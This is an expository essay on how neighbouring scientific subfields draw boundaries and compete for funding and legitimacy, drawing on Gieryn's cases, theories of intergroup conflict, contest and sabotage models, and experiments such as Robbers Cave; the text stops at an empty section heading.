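# Boundary work between scientific subfields that compete for funding and legitimacy

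## What boundary work is and what subfields compete for

Boundary work is what scientists say and do to set their own work apart from that of others as proper science, or as more central or more useful. The American sociologist Thomas Gieryn introduced the term in 1983, mainly to describe how scientists distinguish themselves from clergymen, engineers and supposed quacks. Scientists also draw such boundaries against one another, often between subfields, which are research communities with their own problems, meetings and journals inside or beside a larger discipline. The outcome can affect who gets grants, jobs and public attention.

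### The phrenologists of Edinburgh

One example in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (Gieryn, 1983) is a dispute in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh. Phrenologists believed that the brain consists of separate organs, one for each mental faculty, and that a bigger organ means a stronger faculty. They therefore thought a skilled practitioner could read someone's character from the bumps on the skull. George Combe, their most vocal advocate in the city, had a popular reputation as a legitimate scientist until at least 1820. Anatomists at the medical school and some allies outside it worked to end that reputation.

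Much of the argument was about science in general. The philosopher William Hamilton ran experiments to test Combe's hypothesis that the cerebellum controls sexual activity and is larger in men than in women, and found the opposite. Combe answered that Hamilton's measurements were irrelevant because phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one, and dealt in approximate sizes judged by feel. Hamilton also challenged him to produce one practical anatomist who would stake a reputation on phrenology. Combe replied that the experts had already declared their contempt and could hardly judge fairly, and he told his audiences to observe nature for themselves. The two sides also disagreed about religion. Combe thought phrenology could settle religious questions (it had an organ for "veneration"), while the anatomists, who wanted to avoid conflict with the Church, suggested that he was on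 a quasi-religious mission and had stopped doing science.

Combe lost the argument, and Edinburgh University also refused him its chair of logic. The Edinburgh School of Arts kept phrenologists out of its lecture halls, the Royal Society of Edinburgh rarely accepted their questions for debate, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let Combe form a phrenological section. Respectable physiological psychologists adopted some ideas of Franz Joseph Gall, the founder of phrenology, but still excluded Combe.

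This is boundary work in Gieryn's sense, in which people attribute selected characteristics to science (exact, expert, free of religious ambition) to exclude a rival. Identifying boundary work doesn't settle who was right. The anatomists had the stronger scientific case, but they also had reputations to protect, along with a division of labour in which anatomists studied the body and moral philosophers studied the mind. Phrenologists claimed both. Gieryn qualifies these motives with "may have" and "perhaps", which seems right, because the record of what each side said and what Combe failed to get is much firmer than any explanation of why.

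### Three uses, and a flexible description of science

Gieryn distinguishes three goals of boundary work. Scientists may want to expand their authority into areas that others claim, expel rivals who also call themselves scientists, or protect their autonomy from outside control. The Edinburgh case is an example of expulsion.

His example of expansion is John Tyndall, a physicist who lectured at the Royal Institution in London and campaigned for public support of science when jobs and laboratories were few. Tyndall's obstacles were the clergy, who had authority on questions about nature and over much of education, and the engineers, who could point to the steam engine and the telegraph, which many Britons thought owed little to science. Tyndall described science as useful and empirical when he argued against the clergy, a matter of checking theories against facts. When he argued against the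 engineers, he described it as theoretical, a search for the unseen causes behind the facts that no more needed practical uses to justify it than Homer's *Iliad* did.

Tyndall's shifting descriptions of science were partly opportunistic. If usefulness were the whole case for science, Prime Minister Gladstone could say, as he often did, that the industrialists who profited should pay for it. But Gieryn rejects the cynical reading because science really is both empirical and theoretical, both useful and pure. Tyndall's interests only affected which side he mentioned to which audience. By 1914 public money for civil research had reached £2 million, or 3.6 percent of civil spending. Gieryn thinks the campaign helped, but Tyndall had died two decades earlier, in 1893, so it is unclear how much.

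The example of protecting autonomy is from 1982, when the Reagan administration wanted tighter controls on scientific communication to keep American technology from the Soviet military. That August, the Department of Defense blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due at a meeting of optical engineers. A National Academy of Sciences panel argued in response that basic university research leaked very little of military value, so the government should not restrict it. It also argued that American technological leadership rested on basic research, and noted that federal funding for universities had levelled off. The panel therefore separated basic research from applied work when it discussed controls, but tied the two together when it discussed funding.

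In *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, Gieryn (1998) later examined more such episodes, including cold fusion and organic farming, and found no stable criteria that absolutely separate science from non-science. The practical lesson for studying disputes between subfields is to ask who a scientist's audience was before taking their description of good science at face value.

### Lines inside science

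Gieryn's 1983 paper is mostly about the boundary between science and non-science. Near the end, he briefly remarks that the same rhetoric is "no doubt useful" for separating disciplines, specialties and theoretical orientations within science. This was a plausible guess that others had to test.

Vuolanto (2013), in *Boundary-Work and the Vulnerability of Academic Status*, did so for nursing science at the University of Tampere in Finland. In 1996 the discipline was about 15 years old there, and the Tampere unit had one full professor, one associate professor, two lecturers and an assistant, in the same faculty as medicine. That December the Finnish Association of Sceptics gave its annual Humbug Award to the publisher of a master's thesis on "therapeutic touch", a healing practice. After newspapers reported the award, the department's committee banned certain books and theories, in particular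 any reference to the nursing theorist Rosemarie Rizzo Parse. The ban dumbfounded students whose nearly finished theses cited her.

Vuolanto sorts the arguments in this and a second Tampere conflict by the boundary they concern: within the discipline, between disciplines, between science and society, or between science and other systems of knowledge such as religion or magic. The same text often contained arguments about several of these boundaries. In the therapeutic touch affair, an attack from outside science led a small field to expel one of its own schools of thought. The field was responding to public ridicule rather than a budget cut.

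The accusations probably also change when the boundary is drawn within science. A researcher would find it hard to tell the public that an ecologist in the same department isn't a scientist, but could more easily say that her methods are loose, her questions are peripheral, or her results don't help anyone. The ecologist may also sit on the committee that decides on the researcher's next post, which gives both sides a reason for restraint and a means of doing damage.

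### Competitive, collaborative and configurational boundary work

Gieryn's examples are all contests, and some writers keep the term for contests. Langley, Lindberg and colleagues (2019), in *Boundary Work among Groups, Occupations and Organizations*, reviewed 160 articles and found that this leaves out a good deal. They also count deeds and physical arrangements as well as words. They distinguish:

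- **Competitive** boundary work, in which people build, defend or extend a line to gain an advantage. When new scanning technologies such as MRI arrived, radiologists made sure that hospitals installed the machines in radiology departments and nowhere else. (This is the kind closest to Pierre Bourdieu's and Andrew Abbott's theories of struggle within fields and professions.)
- **Collaborative** boundary work, in which people adjust or blur a line to get shared work done. Nurses take on doctors' tasks when a patient needs it, even though staff may still insist on clear roles when a researcher asks.
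- **Configurational** boundary work, in which someone outside the groups, such as a manager, rearranges the lines between them and so influences where they compete and where they cooperate. A funding agency that gives two subfields separate budgets, or puts them on one review panel, would fit this description.

Groups can combine these kinds of boundary work. French audit firms, for example, first resisted a new oversight body by withholding information and casting doubt on its competence, then gave it resources and ended up regulating jointly with it. Langley and colleagues also report that high-status groups tend to treat the existing boundary as natural and do little to defend it, while lower-status groups argue for their competence in detail. Challengers who succeed seem to do so more through coalitions than through better arguments.

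It is uncertain how far this applies to subfields. Many of the studies were done in hospitals and companies, and only two of the studies of competitive boundary work that the review discusses compared strategies systematically. Most of the competitive studies also begin with a trigger, such as a new technology or a new rule, so undisputed boundaries are largely unstudied. This makes it hard to tell whether scarcity causes hostility, because cases chosen for their conflicts can't show how often money ran short and nobody fought.

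### How a subfield forms and what it needs

Astroparticle physics, which studies particles from space to learn about distant objects and to test fundamental physics, is a well-documented example of a new field. *The Emergence of Astroparticle Physics* (Bonolis, 2026) begins with cosmic-ray physicists, who lost their leading role in discovering new particles once large accelerators started up in the early 1950s. They shifted towards studying the origin and travel of cosmic rays, and over the next decades came to work on the same problems as astronomers, neutrino physicists and cosmologists.

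The field's institutions formed late but quickly. The term "astro-particle" first appeared in print in 1984, as far as Bonolis knows. A school with that name was held at Erice in Sicily in 1987, and a conference series began in 1989. In 1991 the US decadal survey, which sets out astronomers' priorities for the next ten years, included its first panel on particle astrophysics. The journal *Astroparticle Physics* began in 1992, and in 2001 European funding agencies set up a body to coordinate their priorities for the field.

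That sequence covers most of what a subfield needs: grants, posts, students, journals and a seat where people make policy. Combe's list of refusals covers similar ground, with the chair, the lecture halls, the learned society and the section at the national meeting. All of these depend on legitimacy, which means acceptance by other scientists, funders and the public that a kind of work is sound and deserves support. A field with legitimacy can ask for the rest. *Making social sciences foundational to academic medicine*, a current example, objects that many funders favour biomedical methods such as randomised trials, and calls for clinical journals to publish social science.

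These goods differ in how directly one group's gain hurts another. Only one person can hold a chair, and a fixed grant budget is zero-sum. The supply of journals can grow, since a group that can't get into the old ones can found its own. *Mapping the changing structure of science through diachronic periodical embeddings* (2025) treats new journals as a possible sign of a new field. It finds that the set of journals most similar to the journal *AIDS* became stable only in the 2000s, about two decades after doctors identified the disease.

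A subfield can also gain access to journals and funding at different times. According to *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), a study of the rise of deep learning, journals and conferences can open to a new approach fairly quickly, while funding agencies lag because their panels, existing commitments and grant cycles change more slowly. Editors may then favor work for the same novelty that makes funders reject it. A subfield in that position has some legitimacy but little funding, so neither is a reliable measure of the other.

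Convert and Heilbron (2007), in *Where did the new economic sociology come from?*, argue that the new economic sociology of the 1980s owed its relative unity less to a shared approach than to distinguishing itself from an older "economy and society" tradition, neo-Marxism, and an interdisciplinary movement called socioeconomics. The sociologists Scott Frickel and Neil Gross proposed a general theory of scientific and intellectual movements in 2005, which Muehlhauser (2014) summarises in an interview with Frickel, *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*. They hold that such movements are political because every programme for intellectual change involves a wish to alter who gets power, attention and other scarce resources. They also hold that movements do better with access to funding, jobs, prestige and places to meet recruits.

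But Frickel and Gross build contention into their definition of a movement, so their theory can't count as evidence that new fields generally provoke fights. In Bonolis's account, astroparticle physics grew mostly by convergence on shared problems, with two established institutions, the particle physics laboratory CERN and the European Southern Observatory, as joint hosts. *New academic fields as admittance-seeking social movements*, a study of how strategic management rose within the administrative sciences, takes a middle position that seems more realistic. A new field has to differentiate itself, mobilise people and build legitimacy, but it also seeks admission from its neighbours, which limits how hostile it can be towards them.

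### Disagreement, competition and hostility

People often run these together.

**Disagreement** is a difference over what is true or which method works. Hamilton's dispute with Combe over the cerebellum was a disagreement, and would still have been one even if neither had been seeking a job.

**Competition** means that two groups want the same limited thing, whether or not they are hostile to each other. Two teams that apply to the same funding programme compete even if they have never heard of each other.

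**Hostility** here means documented acts or statements meant to deny another group money, posts, publication or standing. A campaign to keep a rival's section out of the national meeting is hostile by this definition, but a harsh, honest review is not.

The word "meant" is hard to apply because people's intentions are poorly recorded. The Tampere ban denied standing to a school of thought, but the committee may only have wanted to rescue the department. Some line-drawing isn't hostile. *Beyond Binaries*, on bioethics and the social sciences, describes social scientists who study how things are and refuse to make claims about how they ought to be. Such "disciplinary ditches" may hamper collaboration, but a researcher who limits her own work in this way takes nothing from other researchers.

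### Actual and perceived scarcity

Scarcity here means less money or fewer posts per researcher than before, or a lower success rate, which is the share of grant applications that funders accept. Because the definition is about change, a field isn't in a period of scarcity just because it has always been poor. Because it counts money per researcher, scarcity can occur even when an agency truthfully reports a record budget. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a budget grows from $100 million to $120 million while the number of researchers grows from 1,000 to 1,500. Money per researcher falls by a fifth, from $100,000 to $80,000.

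When the only evidence is what people believe about funding, the right term is perceived scarcity. *New horizons in the sociology of sport* states that social science is falling further behind technological and medical projects in the competition for research money, with artificial intelligence and quantum computing among the rivals. That may well be correct, but the complaint comes from inside one of the competing fields, and people seeking money normally complain about a lack of it. The 1982 Academy panel's remark about flat funding also came in a document that argued for more funding. Such beliefs still matter because people may act on a shortage they only imagine, but they can't replace budget data over time as evidence of a real one.

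### Four questions for any dispute

With these distinctions, it is possible to put the same questions to very different quarrels:

1. Was money per researcher falling, flat or rising?
2. What did either side do to deny the other money or standing?
3. Did the hostility follow the money, or something else?
4. How did it end?

The third is the hardest to assess, and timing is the most useful evidence. If the attacks began before funding tightened, or continued after it recovered, scarcity explains them only partly, if at all. Hostility during a funding boom is also evidence against scarcity as the cause.

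The answers can be incomplete, as they are for Edinburgh. Gieryn's account gives no figures, so the first question, whether the anatomists were getting poorer, can't be answered from it. The second has a clear answer in the chair, the halls, the Royal Society and the refused section. On the third, Gieryn suggests that the motives were reputation, professional territory, the authority of experts and fear of a religious backlash. He mentions career opportunities but not a shortage of funds. The dispute ended with Combe shut out and some of Gall's ideas in the textbooks.

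## Theories of when neighbouring fields fight

Social scientists have several theories of why neighbouring groups attack each other, and these theories predict different effects from a funding cut. Most were written about groups other than research fields, such as boys at a summer camp, professions or labour unions. Such a theory is useful only if some possible record of budgets and quarrels would count against it, and a few of the best-known ones barely meet that requirement.

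### Incompatible interests or mere categories

Realistic group conflict theory, which the psychologist Muzafer Sherif developed from experiments such as the Robbers Cave summer camp, holds that groups become hostile when their interests are incompatible, so that one can get what it wants only if the other doesn't. ("Realistic" means that the conflict is over real goods.)

Sherif's theory predicts that funding cuts will make fields more hostile to each other only when they compete for the same money. Suppose an agency cuts ecology and genetics by a tenth each. If they have separate budgets, hostility should hardly change, because neither field could have avoided its cut by taking money from the other. If they share a budget, hostility should rise. If they can recover the money only by lobbying parliament together, hostility should fall, because Sherif thought that groups cooperate when they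 share a goal neither can reach alone. It would count against the theory if fields with separate budgets attacked each other as often as fields that share one, or if shared budgets shrank for years and nobody attacked anyone.

Social identity theory, which the psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner set out in 1979, holds that people can favour their own group even when its interests don't conflict with another group's. People take part of their self-esteem from the groups they belong to, so they want those groups to compare well with others. In minimal-group studies, strangers favoured their own group even though an experimenter had assigned them to it on a trivial basis. On this view, a funding cut should strengthen the bias if it threatens a field's rank or makes people think of themselves as ecologists or geneticists, for instance because the agency announces winners and losers by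 field. Otherwise the bias should be about as strong when funding is plentiful. A bias that disappeared whenever fields had separate budgets, however strongly people identified with their fields, would be evidence against the theory.

Favouring one's own side is also different from attacking the other. Social identity theory explains quite well why a panel member might score her own field's proposals a little higher, but it is less good at explaining a campaign to close a rival's section at the national meeting. Tajfel and Turner offered it as a supplement to Sherif's theory, and both could be partly right. A good test would be an agency that splits one research programme into two named programmes without moving any money. Sherif's theory predicts no new hostility there, while Tajfel and Turner's predicts at least some new rivalry.

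### Authority and territory

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, in a 1975 essay, described science as a field in which researchers struggle for scientific authority, by which he meant technical competence combined with social power. The people who judge a researcher's work are mostly her competitors, since few others are able to. Each side in a dispute therefore promotes the definition of good science that suits what it already does well. Established researchers tend to defend the existing standards, and newcomers either rise by those standards or try to overturn them.

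On Bourdieu's account, scientists compete for recognition, which is always scarce, so they struggle even without a budget cut. Tight money should raise the stakes but leave the sides and their arguments much the same. His account would fail if people's views on what counts as good science were unrelated to their position, for example if newcomers and incumbents made the same case for the same methods. Quiet periods are weaker evidence against him, because a follower of Bourdieu can reply that nobody challenges the dominant group when its dominance is complete.

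In *The System of Professions* (1988), the American sociologist Andrew Abbott argued that professions compete over jurisdiction, meaning an accepted claim to a type of work. American clergymen, for example, lost much of the counselling of troubled people to neurologists and later to psychiatrists. Conflict starts when a new technology creates work that nobody controls or when one group leaves some of its work undone. It can end with one group in full control, with a division of the work, or with one group working under another.

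Abbott's theory implies that a funding cut contributes to fights indirectly, when researchers who can no longer get funding for their own topic take up a neighbouring field's problems. It would count against the theory if attacks followed cuts while tasks and techniques stayed the same, especially if the targets did quite different work. A change of tasks isn't enough to cause a fight, since cosmic-ray physicists moved onto astronomers' problems mostly without conflict. One reason may be that a profession's jurisdiction often rests on a licence, whereas no law stops a geneticist from studying ecology.

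### Needing one another, or moving away

In a 1984 book on the organisation of the sciences, Richard Whitley asked how much researchers depend on one another. He called this "mutual dependence" and divided it into two parts: researchers need colleagues' results and techniques to do their own work, and they need to convince colleagues that their problem is important. His second concept, "task uncertainty", covers how reliably a method gives a result others can interpret and how far people agree on which problems matter.

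In management studies, researchers depend little on one another and uncertainty is high. A researcher can do well with one audience and ignore the rest of the field. In particle physics, researchers need the same few machines and have to agree on which to build.

Whitley's theory suggests that scarce funding leads to fights over priorities when one funder controls most of the money and researchers disagree about which problems matter. If funding is equally scarce but comes from ten funders with different preferences, the subfields can pursue separate agendas. The theory would lose support if fights over priorities were just as common among researchers who depend little on each other. Testing this would require measuring dependence before a fight starts, because a fight over priorities makes any field look interdependent.

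Warren Hagstrom, an American sociologist, pointed out in *The Scientific Community* (1965) that competition can also lead scientists to work on different problems. Scientists fear that someone else will publish their result first, so some work faster or keep secrets, and others move to problems that fewer people are working on. Over time, these moves produce specialities whose members have little reason to compete for the same discoveries.

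Tiokhin, Panchanathan and colleagues (2023), in *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science*, a paper on how to reward scientists, also count the pursuit of diverse problems among the benefits of competition. But they add that competition rewards strategically harming rivals whenever their failure improves one's own chances, as when two investigators want the same grant. This is the main limit on Hagstrom's argument, because moving to another topic protects a researcher from being beaten to a discovery, but the new topic may draw on the same budget. A field might therefore become more specialised while having more disputes about money.

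If Hagstrom is right, growing competition should make the topics of neighbouring groups overlap less. More overlap would be evidence against his theory, unless funders paid for only a few fashionable topics and researchers had no others to move to.

### Working through the contest model

In the economics of rivalry, *An Introduction to Contests* defines a contest as a situation in which several agents spend resources such as effort or money to win a prize. Its examples include wars, lawsuits, patents and grants.

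In the standard version there are n equal rivals, a prize worth V, and a cost c for each unit of effort. Rival i puts in effort Gᵢ, and the chance of winning is that rival's share of everyone's effort. The expected payoff is

Gᵢ / (G₁ + … + Gₙ) × V − cGᵢ.

An extra unit of effort raises a rival's chance by the others' total effort divided by the square of everyone's total effort. It is worth adding effort until V times that gain equals c. Since the rivals are equal, they all end up at the same level G, and the condition becomes

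V × (n − 1)G / (nG)² = c, so G = (n − 1)V / (n²c).

At that level of effort, nobody gains by being the only one to change. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. The formula is a special case of one in Corchón's survey *The theory of contests*.

For two subfields with V = 100 and c = 1, each puts in 25 units. Here are some ways in which money could tighten, with the same two subfields as the baseline:

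| Situation | n | V | c | Effort each | Total effort | Prize per rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 100 | 1 | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| Budget halves | 2 | 50 | 1 | 12.5 | 25 | 25 |
| Budget halves, effort costs half as much | 2 | 50 | 0.5 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Number of rivals doubles | 4 | 100 | 1 | 18.75 | 75 | 25 |
| Prize intact, effort costs half as much | 2 | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 100 | 50 |

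The cost c can fall in a shortage because the main cost of lobbying is the research one could have done instead. A laboratory with no money for experiments loses less by writing letters to the ministry. (If both V and c halve, effort in hours returns to 25 each, but the research it displaces is worth only half as much as before.)

In this model, scarcity can either raise or lower total effort. Halving the budget and doubling the number of rivals both cut the prize per rival from 50 to 25, but the first lowers total effort to 25 and the second raises it to 75. A historian who knows only that money per researcher fell therefore can't tell which change the model predicts. Testing the model would require measuring the prize, the number of rivals and the cost of effort separately, then checking whether effort responded to them as the formula predicts.

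Economists have met a similar problem in explaining why civil wars are more common in poor countries and why they break out after bad economic shocks. A common explanation is that people with little else to do give up little by fighting. In *Economic shocks and civil war*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2009) use a model to show that this explains wars after shocks but not the higher rate in poor countries. In the table's terms, lasting poverty is like halving both V and c, whereas a temporary shock lowers c today but leaves most of the long-run prize intact.

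For research, this would mean that a sudden funding freeze is more likely to cause conflict than chronic poverty. When a department's grants stop for a year, its staff still care about a professorship that will last for thirty, and they have more time to fight over it. This is only an analogy, and academics have fewer ways to harm their rivals. But it can be tested, because attacks should cluster after sudden cuts and be no more common in fields that have always been poor than in well-funded ones.

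Unlike the simple model, many grant competitions award many prizes, and scarcity means fewer of them. Gross and Bergstrom (2018) model this case in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*. Investigators have ideas of varying scientific value and choose how strong a proposal to write, and better ideas are easier to write up well. As the share of investigators who can win falls, the average value of the funded projects rises, but the research time wasted per funded proposal rises faster. They chose the numbers in the model for illustration rather than estimating them from data. They also show that, with perfect reviewers, the waste approaches the full value of the funded research when only one of very many proposals can win. If winning also brings prestige or promotion, the waste can exceed that value.

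If reviewers judge proposals perfectly, investigators with weaker ideas stop applying as the share of proposals funded falls, while those who still apply put more work into each proposal. None of this work is directed against a neighbouring field, so it is evidence of competition but not of hostility.

Members of a subfield can leave the lobbying to their colleagues. In models of this problem reviewed by Corchón, a larger group puts in more effort overall but less per member if every member values the prize equally and each further hour of effort is more burdensome than the last. If the winners have to divide the prize, the smaller group may put in more. Grant money has to be divided, while a field's standing is closer to an undivided prize because one member can benefit from it and still leave plenty for the others.

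### From effort to sabotage, and what the model leaves out

Hostility is closer to what economists call sabotage. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015) defines it as a deliberate and costly act that damages a rival's chance of winning. The survey finds that sabotage generally increases with the gap between the winner's prize and the loser's. For instance, teams in Spanish football committed more fouls when the reward for a win rose from two points to three.

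Theory predicts less sabotage when there are more rivals, whereas the effort model predicts more total effort. Damage to one rival also helps all the others, but the saboteur alone bears the burden. Two subfields in one department would then be more likely to attack each other than twenty in a national competition, even though the twenty write far more proposals in total. The evidence is thin. One laboratory experiment found no effect of numbers, but its sabotage hit all opponents at once, which removes the reason for the prediction. Outside sport, there is hardly any field data on sabotage because people rarely record it.

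The simple contest model leaves out at least three things that probably matter for research fields.

The formula has no survival threshold. A loser gets nothing and carries on, but a real subfield may need a minimum amount of money to train students and keep its journal going. The gap between winning and losing then matters more than the size of the prize. Suppose that before a cut the winner gets 100 and the loser 60, a gap of 40. Two rivals with c = 1 each put in 10 units. After the cut the winner gets 80 and the loser only 10. There is much less money overall, but the gap is now 70 and each rival puts in 17.5. This seems to me the most plausible way a smaller budget could produce a worse fight.

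The model also leaves out loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. If two fields compete for 50 units of new money, each puts in 12.5 units. If they compete over which of them loses 50 units of existing money, and each weighs a loss twice as heavily as a gain, they behave as if the prize were 100 units and each puts in 25.

Finally, the model leaves out resentment. *A Conditional Model of Local Income Shock and Civil Conflict*, a statistical study of ethnic groups around the world, finds that lost income leads to violence mainly where people can connect it to an older collective grievance. The link is strongest among groups that have recently lost political status. Fear could have a similar effect. *Mutual fear and civil war* (2008), by Chassang and Padró i Miquel, models how each side's expectation of an attack can lead to conflict. In one of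 the experiments that Chowdhury and Gürtler review, contestants sabotaged each other more when the organiser had chosen the low prizes than when the prizes were low for outside reasons. They may have been punishing the organiser, who lost output as a result. If researchers behave similarly, a cut that a programme officer chose could do more damage to neighbouring fields than an equal cut that parliament imposed on everyone.

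### Crowding among similar groups

The theories above mostly assume that rivals already exist. Organisational ecology, which studies how populations of organisations grow and shrink, starts with the period when a type of organisation is new and its members may need each other. The first few research centres in an unfamiliar subject have trouble explaining what they are, and a tenth centre makes the other nine look more normal. By the time there are a hundred, most people know what such a centre is, and another one mostly takes students and money from the rest.

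The name for this pattern is density dependence, where density means the number of organisations, N. A common formula makes the rate at which new ones appear proportional to

N^a · exp(−bN²),

where a and b are positive. The first part stands for legitimacy, which grows with numbers, and the second for competition, which eventually outweighs it. To find the peak, take the logarithm, a·ln N − bN², and set its slope a/N − 2bN to zero. This gives N = √(a/(2b)).

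With a = 0.5 and b = 0.0001, the peak is at N = √2,500 = 50. The formula gives about 3.1 at N = 10, 5.5 at N = 50, 3.7 at N = 100 and 1.3 at N = 150. If a funding shortage made competition four times as strong, so that b = 0.0004, the peak would fall to N = 25. A population of 15 groups would still gain from newcomers, but a population of 40, which gained from them before, would now be past the peak. On this theory, young, uncrowded fields would be expected to keep supporting each other through a shortage, while older, crowded ones would not.

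In *The Ecology of Organizational Founding* (1987), Hannan and Freeman fitted models of this kind to the founding of national labour unions in the United States from 1836 to 1985. In the best-fitting models, the founding rate had a curved relation to the number of existing unions. Such models use the number of existing organizations, N, to represent both legitimacy and competition, so a curve of the right shape doesn't show that either caused it. *Legitimation, competition and organizational death* (2004), a review of the field, identifies the main problem as finding adequate measures of the two concepts.

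No one appears to have tested the theory directly on research fields. The closest work fits models of contagion to the growth in a single field's authors and papers, which is a different question. A proper test would count neighbouring subfields over several decades, record when each founded its first journal or society, and check whether foundings first rose and then fell as the number already there increased. If they fell from the start, the theory would be wrong for science. Even if the predicted pattern appeared, it would show only that crowded fields start fewer organisations, so a researcher would still need separate records of who attacked whom.

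### Fields that disappear without a fight

A field can also die out without anyone being hostile to it. *A scoping review of simulation models of peer review* (Feliciani, Luo and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulation by Hui Fang in which scarce funding drives some scientific fields extinct while a few dominant ones become monopolies, regardless of the quality of the fields or their research.

The process reinforces itself because peers award the grants, researchers need grants to keep their jobs, and those who stay train the next generation. Suppose (with invented numbers) that an approach with 60 percent of the reviewers wins 65 percent of the grants. If grants determine who stays, it will have about 65 percent of the next generation's reviewers and will win a still larger share. In Fang's simulation, the mainstream reached a monopoly after two or three generations of researchers.

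Liu and Fang (2012), in *Peer review and over-competitive research funding fostering mainstream opinion to monopoly*, compared the model with publications on cosmology since 1950. The Big Bang theory's share of publications, relative to the rival Steady State and Plasma Universe theories, roughly matched the model's numbers. This is weak support, because that share would have risen even under perfectly fair funding. The Big Bang theory gained strong evidence in that period, above all the discovery in 1965 of microwave radiation left over from the early universe. The comparison also concerns rival theories of one subject, a narrower case than neighbouring fields with different questions. Better evidence against the model would be small fields that survive long funding shortages even though reviewers from a larger field control the grants.

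Simulations of this type rarely use real data. Of the 44 modelling papers in the review by Feliciani and colleagues, only 6 compared any prediction with observations, and 12 set at least one parameter from real data.

Another model shows how neglect alone could do harm. *The peer review game* (Bianchi, Grimaldo and colleagues, 2018) simulates scientists who divide their time between writing papers and reviewing other people's. The more time they spend on their own papers, the less accurate their reviews are, and those who publish most get more resources in later rounds. Excessive competition made the selection of papers worse, but some competition helped keep quality high. The model is about individuals, so it can't show whether one field would suffer more than another. But it suggests that a field could get inaccurate reviews in hard times because its reviewers were busy, and its members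 might easily mistake that for an attack.

### Rival predictions

| Theory | When money tightens | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic group conflict | Hostility rises between fields that share a budget, and falls if they can recover the money only together | Fields with separate budgets are just as hostile |
| Social identity | Little change, unless the cut draws attention to field labels or rank | Bias disappears when budgets are separate |
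| Bourdieu | The same sides fight for higher stakes | Views of good science have no relation to position |
| Abbott | Conflict only where researchers move onto a neighbour's tasks | Attacks follow cuts while tasks stay the same |
| Whitley | Fights over priorities where one funder dominates and people disagree about what matters | Such fights are as common where researchers barely need each other |
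| Hagstrom | Researchers spread out into separate specialities | Topics overlap more, although other topics have funding |
| Contest model | Less, equal or more effort, depending on V, n and c | Effort doesn't follow measured changes in V, n and c |
| Sabotage models | More attacks if the gap between winning and losing widens, fewer if there are many rivals | Attacks don't respond to the gap or the number of rivals |
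| Density dependence | Crowded populations found fewer new groups, while uncrowded ones still gain from newcomers | Foundings fall with numbers from the start |
| Fang's simulation | Small fields die out whatever their quality, without any need for hostility | Small fields survive long shortages under a larger field's reviewers |

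## Experiments on scarcity and conflict between groups

An experimenter can change how much two groups have to share and keep everything else the same, which nobody studying a real funding cut can do. But the participants are usually strangers playing for small sums, and hardly any of them are scientists. The experiments suggest that direct competition is often enough to set groups against each other, but the evidence that scarcity does so is much more mixed.

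### Robbers Cave and the camp before it

In the summer of 1954, Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues took 22 boys who did not know one another, most of them eleven years old, to a camp in Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. The researchers posed as camp staff, divided the boys into two groups and kept the groups apart for about a week. Then they announced a tournament of baseball, tug-of-war and other contests, with a trophy, medals and pocket knives for the winning group and nothing for the losers. Within days the groups, who called themselves the Rattlers and the Eagles, were burning each other's flags and raiding each other's cabins.

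Shared meals and films didn't reduce the hostility, and the boys threw food at each other during the meals. The researchers then arranged problems that neither group could solve alone. The water supply failed, a film cost more than either group could afford, and a truck that was supposed to fetch food wouldn't start, so the two groups pulled it with their tug-of-war rope. Hostility faded over several such tasks. In *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* (1961), Sherif and his colleagues report that after the tournament, about 6 percent of the friends the Rattlers named and 7.5 percent of those the Eagles named were from the other group. After the shared tasks, the figures were 36 and 23 percent.

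The Robbers Cave tournament was zero-sum, but nothing at the camp became scarcer, so the study is evidence about competition for a prize that only one side can win. It had no comparison camp without a tournament, and because it followed only one pair of groups, it is statistically a single observation.

Sherif had run a similar camp a year earlier, at Middle Grove in New York State. *The Lost Boys* (2018), by the psychologist Gina Perry, reconstructs it from archives and interviews. The boys at Middle Grove spent their first days together and made friends before the staff split them up. The competition produced little lasting hostility, so the staff took clothes and damaged belongings in the hope that each group would blame the other. The boys discussed what had happened, began to suspect the adults, and made peace. Sherif abandoned the experiment. At Robbers Cave he kept the groups apart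 from the start, so no friendships could form between them.

Later attempts also produced conflicting results. Lutfy Diab ran a camp near Beirut in the 1960s where the fighting became so dangerous that he ended the experiment before the shared tasks. Tyerman and Spencer (1983), in *A critical test of the Sherifs' Robber's Cave experiments*, watched an English scout troop whose patrols competed at their annual camp. These boys had known one another for years, and the competition caused little hostility. Members of neighbouring subfields have often studied in the same departments, so they are more like the scouts than the Rattlers and the Eagles.

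Michael Billig, a British social psychologist, argued in the 1970s that the staff were a third group in the camp, since they set the rules, awarded the prizes and controlled the water. A funding agency has a similar role.

### Bias with nothing to compete for

*Social categorization and intergroup behaviour* (Tajfel, Billig and colleagues, 1971) reports experiments designed to remove every ordinary reason for conflict. Schoolboys aged 14 and 15 estimated numbers of dots or chose between abstract paintings. The experimenters told each boy that his answers had determined his group, but they had assigned him at random. He never learned who else was in it. He then divided points, worth small amounts of money, between two other boys whom he knew only by code number and group, and he could give none to himself.

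One set of options ranged from 7 points for a boy in the chooser's group and 1 for a boy in the other group, through 13 each, to 19 and 25. A boy who only wanted to maximize his own group's points would have chosen 19 and 25, but the average choice was close to 12 and 11. The boys were fairly even-handed, but they gave up several points for their own group to keep the other group from getting ahead.

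So favouritism doesn't require scarcity, but people may be less willing to do harm on such a slight basis. In *Categorization is not enough* (Mummendey et al., 1992), participants distributed unpleasant noise instead of money, and the favouritism mostly disappeared.

Mifune (2022), in *Null results for the steal-framing effect on out-group aggression*, gave Japanese students 600 yen each and placed them in arbitrary groups. They could keep the money or pay into either of two pools that helped their own group, one of which also cost the other group money. In the first of two experiments, with 73 students, they kept 397 yen on average, put 148 into the harmless pool and 55 into the harmful one. Mifune tested whether students would attack more if the instructions made it clear that the other group's losses went to their own group. Students given those instructions put 64 yen into the harmful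 pool, compared with 46 for the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. A second, larger experiment also found no effect. With only 176 students in all, the experiments could have missed a modest effect.

### The nasty neighbour study

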